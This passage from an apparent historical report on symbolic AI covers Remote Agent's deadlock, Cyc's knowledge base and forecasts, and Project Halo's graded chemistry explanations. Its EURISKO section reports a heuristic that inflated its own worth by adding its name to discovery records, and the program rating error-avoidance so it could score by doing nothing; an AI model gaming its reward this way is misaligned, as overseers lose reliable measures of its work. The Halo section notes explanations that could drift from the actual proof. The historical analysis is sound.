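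After the deadlock, the researchers gave themselves a weekend to find its cause without help from the developers. One group read the code on Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled them, and by Sunday morning the model checker had produced the deadlock. The test was not completely blind, because the researchers had heard that the failure involved two processes exchanging signals, and some recognised the pattern from 1997. The test shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but not that it would have found the error unaided in the whole program.

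Pecheur, a member of the group, claims in his slides that verification had found the bug "two years ago". Verification had found the same type of error in 1997, but the faulty lines of code did not exist then.

### What Remote Agent could not diagnose

Livingstone's model covered switches, sensors, valves, thrusters and the data connections between devices, but not the executive's threads. Remote Agent could therefore diagnose why a thruster had no effect, but people had to find the programming error that had stopped Remote Agent itself. The planner represented a little of Remote Agent's own activity, since one timeline reserved time for the next planning session, but this did not help in finding the error.

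One could add the threads to the model as components, but a model based on the design would probably have included the programmers' mistaken belief that their code woke a thread when the other one signaled. Havelund and colleagues similarly argue for checking the code itself, because it can contain serious errors that the design does not reveal. Even a correct diagnosis would have been hard to act on, since Livingstone's repairs went through the executive, which was blocked. Logic also limits what any agent can prove about its own reasoning, however good its model is.

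While it was working, Remote Agent gave some account of what it had done and intended to do. A program on the ground turned its messages into plain English and e-mailed them to 2,000 subscribers, and a web page showed what it had planned to do at any chosen moment of the experiment. These public tools covered only the expected events, including the simulated faults, and did not accurately show the software problems. The plan's constraints also recorded what each activity was for, so a program could have used them to explain why the agent was doing something, but Bernard and colleagues do not describe one.

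The developers put the cost of Remote Agent at $8 million over four years, and much of the work went into the models. Only one or two of them could write the file of goals, a task they called a "black art".

### After Deep Space One

Bernard and colleagues expected an improved version of Livingstone to fly on the experimental X-34 and X-37 vehicles. NASA cancelled the X-34 in 2001. The improved version instead ran in 2004 on the satellite Earth Observing One, where it diagnosed simulated faults. *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications* (Lindsey and Pecheur, 2003) describes a tool that searches many possible situations for errors in Livingstone's diagnoses.

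Onboard planning stayed in use longer than the diagnosis program. From 2003 until the Earth Observing One satellite was retired in 2017, a different JPL planner on board rearranged the satellite's observations, for example to look again at an erupting volcano. A descendant of Remote Agent's planner helped schedule the work of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, but it ran on Earth, where people could change its plans before sending them.

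In 2025 and 2026, spacecraft use onboard planning, but mostly for narrow tasks. The Perseverance rover on Mars has a planner that reschedules activities when earlier ones take more or less time or energy than expected. In 2025, JPL tested software that let a small satellite look ahead for clouds and decide whether a picture would be worth taking. That December, JPL had generative AI choose the waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives, and engineers checked the resulting commands in a simulation before sending them to Mars.

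## Cyc: building a comprehensive knowledge base

Remote Agent's models described one spacecraft, and MYCIN's rules described a few infections. LeBouthillier's claim was about an agent modeled on Cyc, with much broader knowledge. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in Austin, Texas, in 1984 to write down in logic what nearly everyone knows, and he worked on it until he died in 2023.

Lenat (1995) gives examples of what such a knowledge base should contain: people have to be awake to eat; nobody can remember events that have not happened yet; half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave these things out because stating them would confuse or insult readers. Lenat therefore decided that people would have to enter them by hand.

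Most of the evidence about Cyc comes from the people who built it. Cycorp, the company Lenat formed in 1995 to continue the work, has published little about how well the program performs. The most detailed outside account is *Cyc*, a critical essay from 2025 in which Liu reconstructs the project's history from archived documents and concludes that it failed.

### EURISKO's most successful rule

Two earlier programs that made discoveries led Lenat to Cyc. The first, AM, was his thesis project at Stanford in 1976. He gave it 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding interesting new concepts. He reported that it discovered the natural numbers and the primes, but after a while it produced little of interest. Lenat thought it had used up its heuristics, so he wrote a second program, EURISKO, that could also invent heuristics.

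In 1981 Lenat entered EURISKO in a tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of warships within a budget. Most players built about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, of which 75 were slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982. Lenat helped by removing heuristics he thought were bad each morning and adding others, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%.

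EURISKO gave each heuristic a number called its worth, and used heuristics with a high worth more often. It also recorded which heuristics had produced each discovery. When a discovery turned out to be valuable, the worth of those heuristics rose. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO made for itself, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat read it and at first could not understand why it was so good. He found the answer by watching it run. With an invented heuristic H12 as the real discoverer, it worked like this:

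```
H12 makes a promising conjecture     discoverers: H12
H59 runs                             discoverers: H12, H59
the conjecture gets a high value     worth rises for H12 and H59
```

H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced something valuable. Lenat had designed the language H59 was written in and could read the rule. But its success depended on how the rest of the program used the list, which he could not tell from the rule alone.

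If EURISKO had been able to consult its records and explain why it used H59 so often, it would have replied that H59 had a high worth because it had contributed to many discoveries. The high worth did cause the frequent use, but the record of discoveries was false because H59 had altered it. Lenat wanted discoveries and used worth to measure them, but H59 had raised its own worth without discovering anything.

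Preventing this was difficult because EURISKO's heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code where the heuristics could not modify it. He had a similar problem when EURISKO began to rate avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, which meant it could do well by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

EURISKO too stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that people keep having them because they can draw analogies from a vast store of everyday knowledge. He also said in WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) that around 1983 he noticed almost every branch of artificial intelligence hitting "the same brick wall", a lack of common sense. One of his favourite examples was a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had told it about reddish spots.

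### Forty years of forecasts

Lenat compared the project to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to understand ordinary text. It would then learn mainly by reading, and once it had read everything, it would do experiments. Liu's history makes it possible to compare his forecasts with what happened:

| Forecast made | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
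| 1985 | 400 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993 | The team switched to encoding what the articles took for granted |
| About 1990 | Some ten million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which Cyc would learn mostly by reading | About one million assertions in 1995 |
| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years | People still entered knowledge by hand |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | About 15 million assertions in 2015 |

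The team did make progress in these years. Around 1990 it rewrote Cyc in a more expressive language and had to re-enter much of the knowledge, which partly explains why the total in 1995 was no higher than what Lenat had claimed five years earlier. But nobody had a reliable way to tell how much knowledge would be enough. One estimate was that Cyc could teach itself once it had ten million facts. Another, from about the same time, was that a million assertions covered 0.1% of common sense and Cyc would need at least 10%, or 100 million assertions.

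In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and turned to selling it more widely. He said most of what remained to be added was specific to fields such as finance or cancer medicine. Yet *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, still describes people checking every new axiom by hand. The system was supposed to acquire knowledge by reading, but it needed common sense to read, and Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc's understanding of English was often not good enough.

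### CycL

Cyc began with *frames*, which are records with labelled slots, such as a horse's colour and owner. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a logical language that includes all of first-order logic and goes beyond it. The reason was that people constantly talk about what others want, fear and believe. Suppose Ann believes that the hospital robot wants the medicine to be at the ward. In simplified notation:

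```
believes(ann, wants(robot, at(medicine, ward)))
```

First-order logic would treat the inner parts as names of conditions, but CycL allows them to be whole sentences. CycL also allows statements about predicates and about other statements. A CycL sentence can describe what the reasoning program is trying to do at a given moment and why, and an agent would need such sentences to explain its own objectives.

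The drawback of this expressiveness is that higher-order logic, as logicians usually interpret it, has no proof procedure that is both sound and complete. First-order logic does have one, and Cyc's designers gave up that advantage.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with a question that needs only the first-order part. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program has six rules of thumb:

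```
A daughter is one of a person's children.
People love their children.
A first step is a significant accomplishment.
Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.
People are happy to find out that someone they love
    has accomplished something significant.
People smile when something makes them happy.
```

The program assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction, as Green's QA3 did. It derives that the person loves the daughter and has seen her accomplish something significant, and is therefore happy and smiling. If asked why, it can list these steps. The program derived the answer, which nobody had stored, from more basic statements.

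The six rules imply that the person knows the daughter walked, but not that the person knows it was her first step. A father who had been away for a month might assume she had been walking for weeks. Someone would have to write another rule to cover this, and a person reading the list is likely to make the missing inference without noticing.

A well-chosen general rule can replace many specific ones. To conclude that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals, Cyc could use a rule that no moose is a mouse. But 10,000 kinds of living thing make about 50 million pairs, and nobody could write a rule for each pair. Cyc's team connected it to the biological classification of species and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

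### Arguments for and against

Most of Cyc's rules are true only by default. For example, people usually love their children, but some don't. Cyc can therefore find arguments for and against the same conclusion, and it uses further rules to choose between them. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, Fred probably does too. But if most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque, he probably speaks Basque. Cyc chooses the second argument because it is more specific.

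Cyc can present both arguments, so it can answer a contrastive question. If someone asks why it concluded Basque and not Spanish, it can answer that the rule about Vitoria is more specific than the rule about Spain. MYCIN's certainty factors, by contrast, reduced the evidence to a number. But most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish at home, so if somebody entered the rule from this example, Cyc would explain clearly and faithfully how it reached a false conclusion.

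Default rules do not remove every conflict. In ordinary logic, a contradiction entails every sentence, so a knowledge base containing both "there are Jedi" and "there are no Jedi" could be used to prove anything. To keep such statements apart, Cyc divides its knowledge into *contexts*, also called microtheories. The first statement belongs to the context of *Star Wars* and the second to that of the real world. Other contexts cover a period, a place or what a group believes. A context can inherit knowledge from more general ones, and Cyc has rules for deciding when a conclusion from one context also holds in another.

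Contexts also keep statements short, since a statement in the context for 2023 doesn't have to mention the year. But someone has to choose the context for each statement. In a 2010 study of ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for researchers, Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran found that even a trained person could take several minutes to choose the right one.

### Why Cyc's general prover went unused

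A general theorem prover could in principle work on anything written in CycL, but it was far too slow, so the team separated Cyc's knowledge from its reasoning methods. Each statement has a version in CycL and may have others in formats that special reasoning programs can process quickly. Cyc had 20 of these programs by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

One special reasoner handles relations such as "is located in". To decide whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to work through dozens of steps, from city to state to country and up. The special reasoner stores the results of all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. Another solves quadratic equations with the usual formula, and a third balances chemical equations.

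When Cyc receives a question, the fastest reasoner that can make progress works on it. The others then try to solve what remains, and this repeats until one finds the answer or time runs out. The team often added a reasoner after Cyc found a correct answer too slowly. They showed Cyc's steps to human experts, asked how the experts avoided needing so many, and turned the reply into a program. Lenat and Marcus say Cyc got its method for balancing chemical equations this way.

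The general prover remained as a last resort until Lenat's team noticed that it had timed out on more than a million consecutive queries that reached it. They switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc may still fail to answer a question that doesn't suit any of its special reasoners, even if the answer follows from what it has stored.

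The special reasoners also complicate explanations. Someone who asks why Austin is in the Milky Way wants the chain of reasoning, but a program that only looks up the result must also store that chain or reconstruct it. Lenat and Marcus state that Cyc produces a complete record of its steps, with the source of every fact and rule it used. They do not describe how the special reasoners contribute to this record.

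### Twenty-five million rules at 80 minutes each

Published figures for the size of Cyc differ mainly because they come from different years. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) gives 15 million rules. In a 2019 presentation, Lenat said the 120,000 assertions added for one project made up 0.5% of the knowledge base, which implies a total of 24 million. Cycorp claimed more than 25 million in 2021, and Liu gives 30 million as the final figure. Some of these sources count "rules" and others count "assertions", a broader term that also includes simple facts.

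The figure for labour, 2,000 person-years, is what one would expect from the 50 people working for four decades whom Lenat and Marcus describe. At about $100,000 per person-year, it also agrees with Liu's total cost of $200 million. But it does not fit Lenat's estimate that each rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to draw the knowledge out of someone and test the result:

```
25 million rules × 80 minutes        = 33.3 million hours
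33.3 million hours ÷ 2,000 per year  = about 16,700 person-years
```

That is more than eight times the 2,000 person-years, or four million hours, that Cycorp reports. At this speed, people could have written only three million rules in that time, even if they had done nothing else. The reported labour averages less than ten minutes for each of the 25 million rules.

Most entries must therefore have taken much less than 80 minutes. Re-entering a million assertions in the early 1990s took the team 100 person-years, or 12 minutes per assertion, presumably because people had already thought the knowledge through. Later tools suggested how to generalise a statement and warned of conflicts with existing ones. For a database on terrorism, lightly trained analysts entered facts such as the year a group was founded. They filled in forms that Cyc had partly completed, at up to 100 assertions an hour.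 Cyc also contains a dictionary of about 200,000 English words and phrases, with statements about each.

Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and 70 cents after 2015. If a person-year of 2,000 hours costs $100,000, or $50 an hour, the time spent on each assertion fell from six minutes to less than one. Liu suggests that the later entries may mostly have been specialised knowledge for customers, which is easier to formalise because businesses have often already written it down.

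This explanation is hard to reconcile with Lenat and Marcus, who say that people wrote tens of millions of assertions by hand and that almost all of them are general rules of thumb. Either the 80 minutes applied only to a small, difficult minority of the assertions, or Cyc contains far more simple facts than they suggest. Without a published breakdown, we cannot tell how much of the knowledge base is common sense, which was supposed to distinguish Cyc from an ordinary expert system.

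### What customers used it for

The best-documented uses of Cyc are programs that answer questions. The Terrorism Knowledge Base, which Cycorp built between 2004 and 2008, covered more than 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. A user typed a question in English, and Cyc offered fragments of CycL that might express it. The user picked the right ones, and Cyc combined them and returned an answer with its chain of reasoning. In a 2006 talk, Lenat showed Cyc identifying Phoenix as the American city that would be most vulnerable to an anthrax attack in summer.

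Cyc's common sense had gaps. In 2003, *U.S. News & World Report* described a scenario Cyc had developed for an attack on the Hoover Dam, which is in the desert, using 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives.

Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital in Ohio, used Cyc to find patients for studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) gives the example "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a pericardial window is an operation on the sac around the heart). The program was supposed to return the right patients and its reasons for selecting them. Lenat said in 2019 that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries had been in the knowledge base before the project began. This is the company's own figure, but if it is right, it is good evidence that broad knowledge can be reused.

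Another project with the clinic came closer to reasoning from first principles. Researchers had found statistical links between mutations and diseases, many of them misleading. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could lead from the mutation to the disease. For example, a mutation might affect a nearby gene and change a protein, which about ten steps later would disturb the way the body breaks down bone and cause early osteoporosis. Some chains predicted other effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in patients' records. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc worked far faster when it had a link to explain than when it searched for plausible chains without one. They do not say how many of its explanations were right.

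Other customers included the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, and American intelligence agencies. Liu found detailed descriptions of only the terrorism and heart-surgery systems. He also argues that companies such as Oracle and IBM sold similar services without Cyc's common-sense knowledge. However, outside examiners graded Cyc's answers and explanations in Project Halo, a chemistry test.

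### Could Cyc explain an objective?

In these applications, people set the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Planning played a smaller role. Lenat and Marcus mention it only as something an AI could do by combining other abilities, such as deduction and weighing arguments. Cyc could use the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner, a program from the University of Maryland, to order its reasoners when someone already knew the sequence of work. This planner breaks a task into smaller ones using methods that people have written, so it depends on a plan library.

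Lenat hoped that Cyc would support agents with goals. A magazine illustration from 1991 shows how a program might work out why someone called Clyde wants a wrench. The program follows stored links back from the wrench and infers that Clyde has not eaten lately. Lenat expected agents to reason forwards from a situation to goals of their own, and backwards to explain the goals of others. An agent that reached a goal by reasoning forwards would have a record of where the goal came from, which SHRDLU and Remote Agent lacked.

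The program infers Clyde's goal from general knowledge of what people want, so it may be wrong about him. If it explained its own behaviour by the same method, it might give a reason that usually leads agents to act as it did but played no part in this case. To explain itself faithfully, it would have to consult the record of its own reasoning.

CycL can express such a record. Lenat and Marcus also include a self-model, covering what the system is doing and why, among their 16 requirements for trustworthy AI. They describe how Cyc meets some of these, including speed, contexts and defaults, but give no example of Cyc explaining a goal of its own. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that Cyc could explain its conclusions, but shows only that CycL could express the sentences needed to explain its objectives.

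Any complete answer would have to include Cyc's settings. Cyc's reasoners estimate how long they will need. Cyc doesn't call on those that would be too slow, and it interrupts those that exceed their estimates. By 2007 users could adjust more than 150 settings, including the time limit and the maximum number of reasoning steps. A different setting might lead Cyc to find another argument and reach a different conclusion, even with the same knowledge base. The hospital robot's tie-break similarly affected its route.

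### The dispute over hand-written common sense

Some critics rejected the approach before Cyc had produced any results. Drew McDermott had been a prominent supporter of expressing common sense in logic, but in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987) he argued that this work wrongly assumed that much of human thought is deduction, or close to it. If it isn't, researchers cannot first write down what everyone knows and work out later how a program will use it.

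Cyc partly escapes this objection because it weighs arguments instead of requiring proofs. McDermott seems to have been right on the second point, since the team found it could not rely on a general method to use the knowledge and wrote more than a thousand programs for particular kinds of problem.

In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour symbolic methods, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do, and that there were few published examples even of its common-sense reasoning. The following year Davis suggested that Cycorp choose its own task and show Cyc doing it impressively.

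Marcus was therefore an unexpected co-author for Lenat in 2023. Their paper explains Cyc's design more openly than most earlier accounts, but it contains no test results. It contrasts Cyc with language models, which at the time invented sources and made mistakes no person would make. ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. The paper does not report how Cyc would have answered the same questions, and language models have improved greatly since then.

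Lenat himself had long recommended the *Winograd schemas* as a test. These are pairs of sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat held that a program needed common sense to tell the difference and that it could not learn common sense from scratch. In 2019, however, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that a language model trained on many similar sentences answered about 90% of the original schemas correctly. Liu found no published score for Cyc.

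This result counts against Lenat's view that only hand-written knowledge could solve such problems, though there may still be other reasons to give a system such knowledge. A language model can pick the right meaning of "they" without having a stored rule about councils and violence that a person could inspect or correct. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with a language model, so that Cyc would check the model's output and the model would help write new CycL.

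Liu asks why Cyc was not learning by itself if Lenat had solved the main technical problems by 1990, as he said, and had nearly given it enough knowledge to do so by 2015. Liu answers that much of what people mean in ordinary language may not translate into a language like CycL at all. The evidence for this is indirect. The few published examples of Cyc translating English are simple sentences such as "Bill Clinton sleeps", and its main applications asked users to choose from interpretations that Cyc offered.

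Liu also quotes anonymous former employees who said that programmers often wrote code by hand to produce results that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from its knowledge. Liu treats these reports as unverified. If they are true, some of Cyc's demonstrations were weaker evidence of reasoning from first principles than they appeared.

Some researchers still accept Lenat's starting point. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees that a useful AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge about the world, though he asks how people should encode and use it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes up Lenat and Marcus's requirements but looks for a simpler system to meet them. It describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

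Vinay Chaudhri and colleagues drew a similar lesson in *A Community-Driven Vision for a New Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), which followed a workshop of more than 50 researchers. They want a broad store of knowledge that anyone can check and use, built from modules that many groups contribute and try out in practical applications. This would address the complaint that outsiders cannot evaluate Cyc, but coordinating so many groups would again be a problem. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams at Cycorp usually got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent.

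### Cycorp after Lenat

Cycorp released a subset of Cyc called OpenCyc in the early 2000s but withdrew it in 2017, saying that people had confused it with Cyc itself. ResearchCyc closed in about 2019, and outside researchers have had no current version to test since then.

Cycorp was still advertising Cyc to businesses in 2025, after Lenat's death. Lenat had said in 2022 that business customers could support the company without government contracts. Liu wrote to Cycorp to ask how large the knowledge base was, who now led the company, whether hospitals still used Cyc and whether the company had tried it on any public benchmark. Cycorp did not reply. As of 2026, the evidence for Cyc's abilities therefore still comes mainly from what Lenat and his colleagues said about it.

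## Project Halo: logical systems graded on answers and explanations

Cycorp has published few test results, but in one project outside examiners graded Cyc's work alongside that of two competitors. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle", a program to tutor science students and help researchers. To find out what existing technology could do, it paid three teams to prepare their systems for a chemistry exam. The examiners gave one mark for each answer and another for its explanation, whereas the doctors who evaluated MYCIN never saw its explanations.

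### Four months, 70 pages, 100 questions

The three teams were Cycorp, the German software company Ontoprise, and a group led by SRI that included the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing. Each had four months to encode 70 pages of a first-year college chemistry textbook in its own logical language. The pages covered amounts of substances in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. Vulcan preferred chemistry to physics partly because these pages didn't require the systems to interpret diagrams.

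Vulcan then locked the finished systems on its own computers and released 100 new questions similar to those in the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school students take to earn college credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions by hand into their logical languages, and a committee checked that no translation gave a system extra help. Half the questions were multiple-choice and many of the rest had several parts, so there were 168 items in all.

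Three chemistry professors, working independently, gave each item 0, ½ or 1 for the answer and the same for the explanation. To earn full marks an explanation had to be not only correct and logical but also succinct, according to UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, a 2004 web page by SRI's partners. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, report the average scores:

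| Team | Answers | Explanations | Running time in the exam | Running time after later repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | 5 hours | about half an hour |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | 2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | over 12 hours | about 27 hours |

Cycorp's time went up because its first run had crashed and then reached the time limit.

Cycorp also lost marks through poor exam technique. When its system couldn't prove that any of the five options was right, it tried to prove options wrong, and sometimes answered with two or more of the remaining letters, which earned no credit. On the longer quantitative questions, where this could not happen, Cycorp's answers were slightly better than the others'.

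Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the company could not show that the extra knowledge had helped. Although a chemistry exam is not the best test of the benefits of common sense, one section included questions that needed a little of it, and SRI did clearly better than Cycorp on that section.

All three teams spent roughly $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for the 70 textbook pages. SRI's work took 28 person-months, or more than eight working days per page. Chemists accounted for six of those months and an "explanation engineer" for three.

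### A grade of 3

Angele, Moench and colleagues (2005) describe the performance of all three systems in *Halo I* as "comparable to the human median". They based this on converting the scores into AP grades, which run from 1 to 5. According to Barker and colleagues, SRI's 49% was equivalent to a 3, enough for course credit at some good universities. The students' average grade of 2.82 is a mean, not a median.

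The conversion assumed that the system would have done as well on the rest of the syllabus, which nobody had encoded. The systems also received the questions already translated into logic, whereas students had to read them. Barker and colleagues add that the questions only resembled real AP questions and that wrong answers were not penalized. The claim fits SRI's result better than Cycorp's 37%, and it applies only to the systems' answers, not their explanations, because students do not have to explain multiple-choice answers.

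### Nickel hydroxide

One question asked what happens when someone mixes solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. The options included (c), that nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate will form, and (d), that nickel hydroxide will *precipitate*, or come out of the solution as a solid.

Both starting substances are ionic compounds, each made of positive and negative ions. SRI's knowledge base defined a reaction between two such compounds as a *metathesis* reaction, in which they swap partners. In outline, its proof was:

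```
given   the reaction mixes Ni(NO3)2 and NaOH
1       both are ionic, so it is a metathesis reaction     definition
2       its products are Ni(OH)2 and NaNO3                 law of swapped partners
3       Ni(OH)2 does not dissolve in water                 solubility table
4       so Ni(OH)2 is a precipitate                        definition
```

The program had to classify the reaction in step 1 before it could use the law in step 2. Nobody had stored the fact that these two solutions produce a precipitate, so the program worked it out from general laws of chemistry. This was reasoning from first principles in the sense used for planning and diagnosis.

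SRI's program recorded every rule it used, but the full record was unreadable. It included matching variables, splitting up compound statements and converting units. The engineers therefore attached a template to each rule that they thought worth explaining. The one for step 4 was roughly:

```
print first     an insoluble product of a reaction is a precipitate
then explain    the solubility of this product
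print last      therefore [product] is a precipitate
```

The middle line called up the template for step 3, whose text appeared, indented, between the first line and the last. Steps without a template printed nothing. The result, somewhat condensed, was:

```
The reactants are ionic, so this is a metathesis reaction.
Each positive ion joins the other compound's negative ion,
which gives Ni(OH)2 and NaNO3.
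An insoluble product is a precipitate.
    Ni(OH)2 consists of Ni2+ and OH-.
    The textbook's table gives that pair as insoluble.
Therefore Ni(OH)2 is a precipitate. The answer is (d).
```

A student could learn from this, but it doesn't explain why (d) is a better answer than (c), which is also true according to step 2. The reason for preferring (d) presumably lay in how SRI's team had translated the options, and no template covered that.

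### Text that could drift from the proof

The engineers had to write many rules twice, once in logic and once in English. Barker and colleagues admit that nothing in the program checked that the two agreed. An engineer could also choose supporting facts for the explanation that the program had not used in the proof. If someone corrected a law of chemistry but forgot to update its English template, the program would reason with the new law while its explanation still stated the old one.

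The graders saw only the printed text, so their marks for explanation could reflect whether it was good chemistry, but not whether it described what the program had done.

Ontoprise kept its explanations somewhat closer to the proof. Its program first answered the question and wrote a log of each rule it used, with the values it had put into the rule. It then ran a second time, treating the log as a new set of facts and applying explanation rules to it. In one example, the task was to find the acid-dissociation constant Kₐ, which measures how readily an acid gives up hydrogen ions. The solution had a concentration of 0.2 and a pH of 3. The log named the rule used and these two numbers, and from them the second run produced an explanation of this calculation:

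```
pH = 3, so [H+] = 0.001
Ka = [H+][A-] / [HA] = 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.000005
```

The second run also worked by inference, so it could in principle have merged repeated steps or adapted the text to different readers. Ontoprise ran out of time to do this and mostly used a fixed text for each rule, much as SRI did.

Cycorp needed no templates, since Cyc could already turn any statement into English by translating its parts and putting them together. Cyc produced an explanation for every question it answered correctly, and the graders seldom found mistakes in these explanations. But the English was clumsy, and some explanations ran to more than 16 pages. When a question needed a lot of arithmetic, Cyc set out every operation, and the graders complained that this buried the chemistry.

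Cycorp's explanations were therefore the most closely connected to the proof and got the lowest marks. Wrong answers lowered those marks more than the explanations' length did, because a system rarely earned anything for explaining an answer it got wrong. SRI and Ontoprise each earned about 73 explanation marks for every 100 answer marks, and Cycorp earned about 65. At the others' rate, Cycorp would have scored 27% for explanations instead of 24%. The other nine points that separated it from SRI came from having fewer correct answers.

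### Knowing what to leave out

A program can shorten a proof by dropping the steps that the reader would supply without help, but which steps those are depends on the reader. In the nickel question, a chemist needs only to be told that nickel hydroxide is insoluble. A student who has never heard that compounds can exchange ions needs nearly every line, and a student who has forgotten what a precipitate is needs the definition most. The proof is the same for all three and contains no information about the reader.

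SRI's engineers based the templates on their guesses about their reader, an examiner marking an AP paper. The graders still found many of SRI's explanations too long, especially when a passage recurred several times with small changes. They wanted one general statement instead. They found other explanations too short, for instance when the program looked up an equilibrium constant without explaining how one might derive it.

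A program that chose what to explain would need a model of what its reader already knows, just as a robot needs one to correct a person's mistaken beliefs about its plan. Or it could give a short explanation and let the reader ask for more, as MYCIN did with its WHY and HOW commands. UT-Austin points out that this was not possible in the exam, because the graders worked from printed answers.

The pilot therefore shows that people can turn formal proofs into explanations that experts will often accept. It shows less about whether an agent could explain its objectives, because the three systems' only goal was to answer the questions they received, and nobody asked them to explain that goal.

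### Where the marks went

Before the exam, Vulcan and the teams agreed on a taxonomy of the ways such systems fail. Afterwards they traced every lost mark and tried to assign it to a category. They found the categories too coarse and imprecise, but all the systems had three problems in common: mistakes in representing the chemistry, poor explanations, and the difficulty of predicting how much a richer language would slow a system down.

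Many of the mistakes in chemistry arose because the people writing the logic were not chemists. For example, SRI's engineers stored the statement that only positive ions can be *Lewis acids*, substances that accept a pair of electrons, although many neutral molecules can be too. They also assumed that every question about an ionic equation concerned substances in solution, but one on the exam involved heating to 300 °C.

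The teams had also approached the task differently. Vulcan had given them the textbook pages and 50 sample questions. SRI started with the questions, worked out what knowledge each one required, then looked for more questions in other AP tests. Ontoprise encoded the textbook first. Its system could then handle about 30% of the sample questions, and revision raised this to about 70%. Cycorp also began with the text, to avoid fitting its knowledge too closely to the samples, but later had to rework much of that knowledge.

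SRI started from the questions and was also the only team to have chemists helping from the beginning, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to its first place.

Some questions defeated all three systems. One asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the value was acceptable. With the figures given, the usual shortcut yields:

```
[H+] = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸
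pH   = −log [H+] ≈ 7.4
```

A pH above 7 would make the solution alkaline, which is absurd for an acid in water. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions from water, which here outnumber those from the phenol. To answer in full, a system would have had to examine its own formula and explain why it did not apply. Another question was about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and the 3 in 3HNO₃. SRI's knowledge base treated the two numbers differently, but the engineers had not recorded that decision in a form the program could reason about. An agent has the same problem when asked whether its stated goal was the real reason for its choice.

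### Biologists who write their own axioms

In 2004 Vulcan began a second phase, meant to let scientists enter the knowledge themselves. Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues (2010), in *Project Halo Update*, describe the system that came out of it, AURA, which SRI built with its earlier partners. A biologist draws a diagram in which, for example, an arrow labelled "has part" leads from "cell" to "ribosome". AURA converts the arrow into a rule:

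```
∀c ( cell(c) → ∃r ( ribosome(r) ∧ has-part(c, r) ) )
```

The formula means that every cell has a ribosome, but the biologist never sees it. AURA also guesses that two parts in a diagram are the same object if they look alike, which fills in details that biologists leave out. This inference is unsound, but Gunning and colleagues say that it rarely causes errors in practice.

Other people then typed questions in a simplified English, after four hours of training. They had to leave out irrelevant details. Mark Greaves of Vulcan said in Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* (2008) that a question about dropping a rock from a wall would fail if it said an alien dropped the rock. They also had to split each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no questions. One multiple-choice question describes a cell with a wall,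 a nucleus and a large central vacuole, and asks what it probably is. AURA could correctly answer that it is a eukaryotic cell, because it has a nucleus. But the best choice is "plant cell", which is more specific, and the simplified English did not allow the word "probably".

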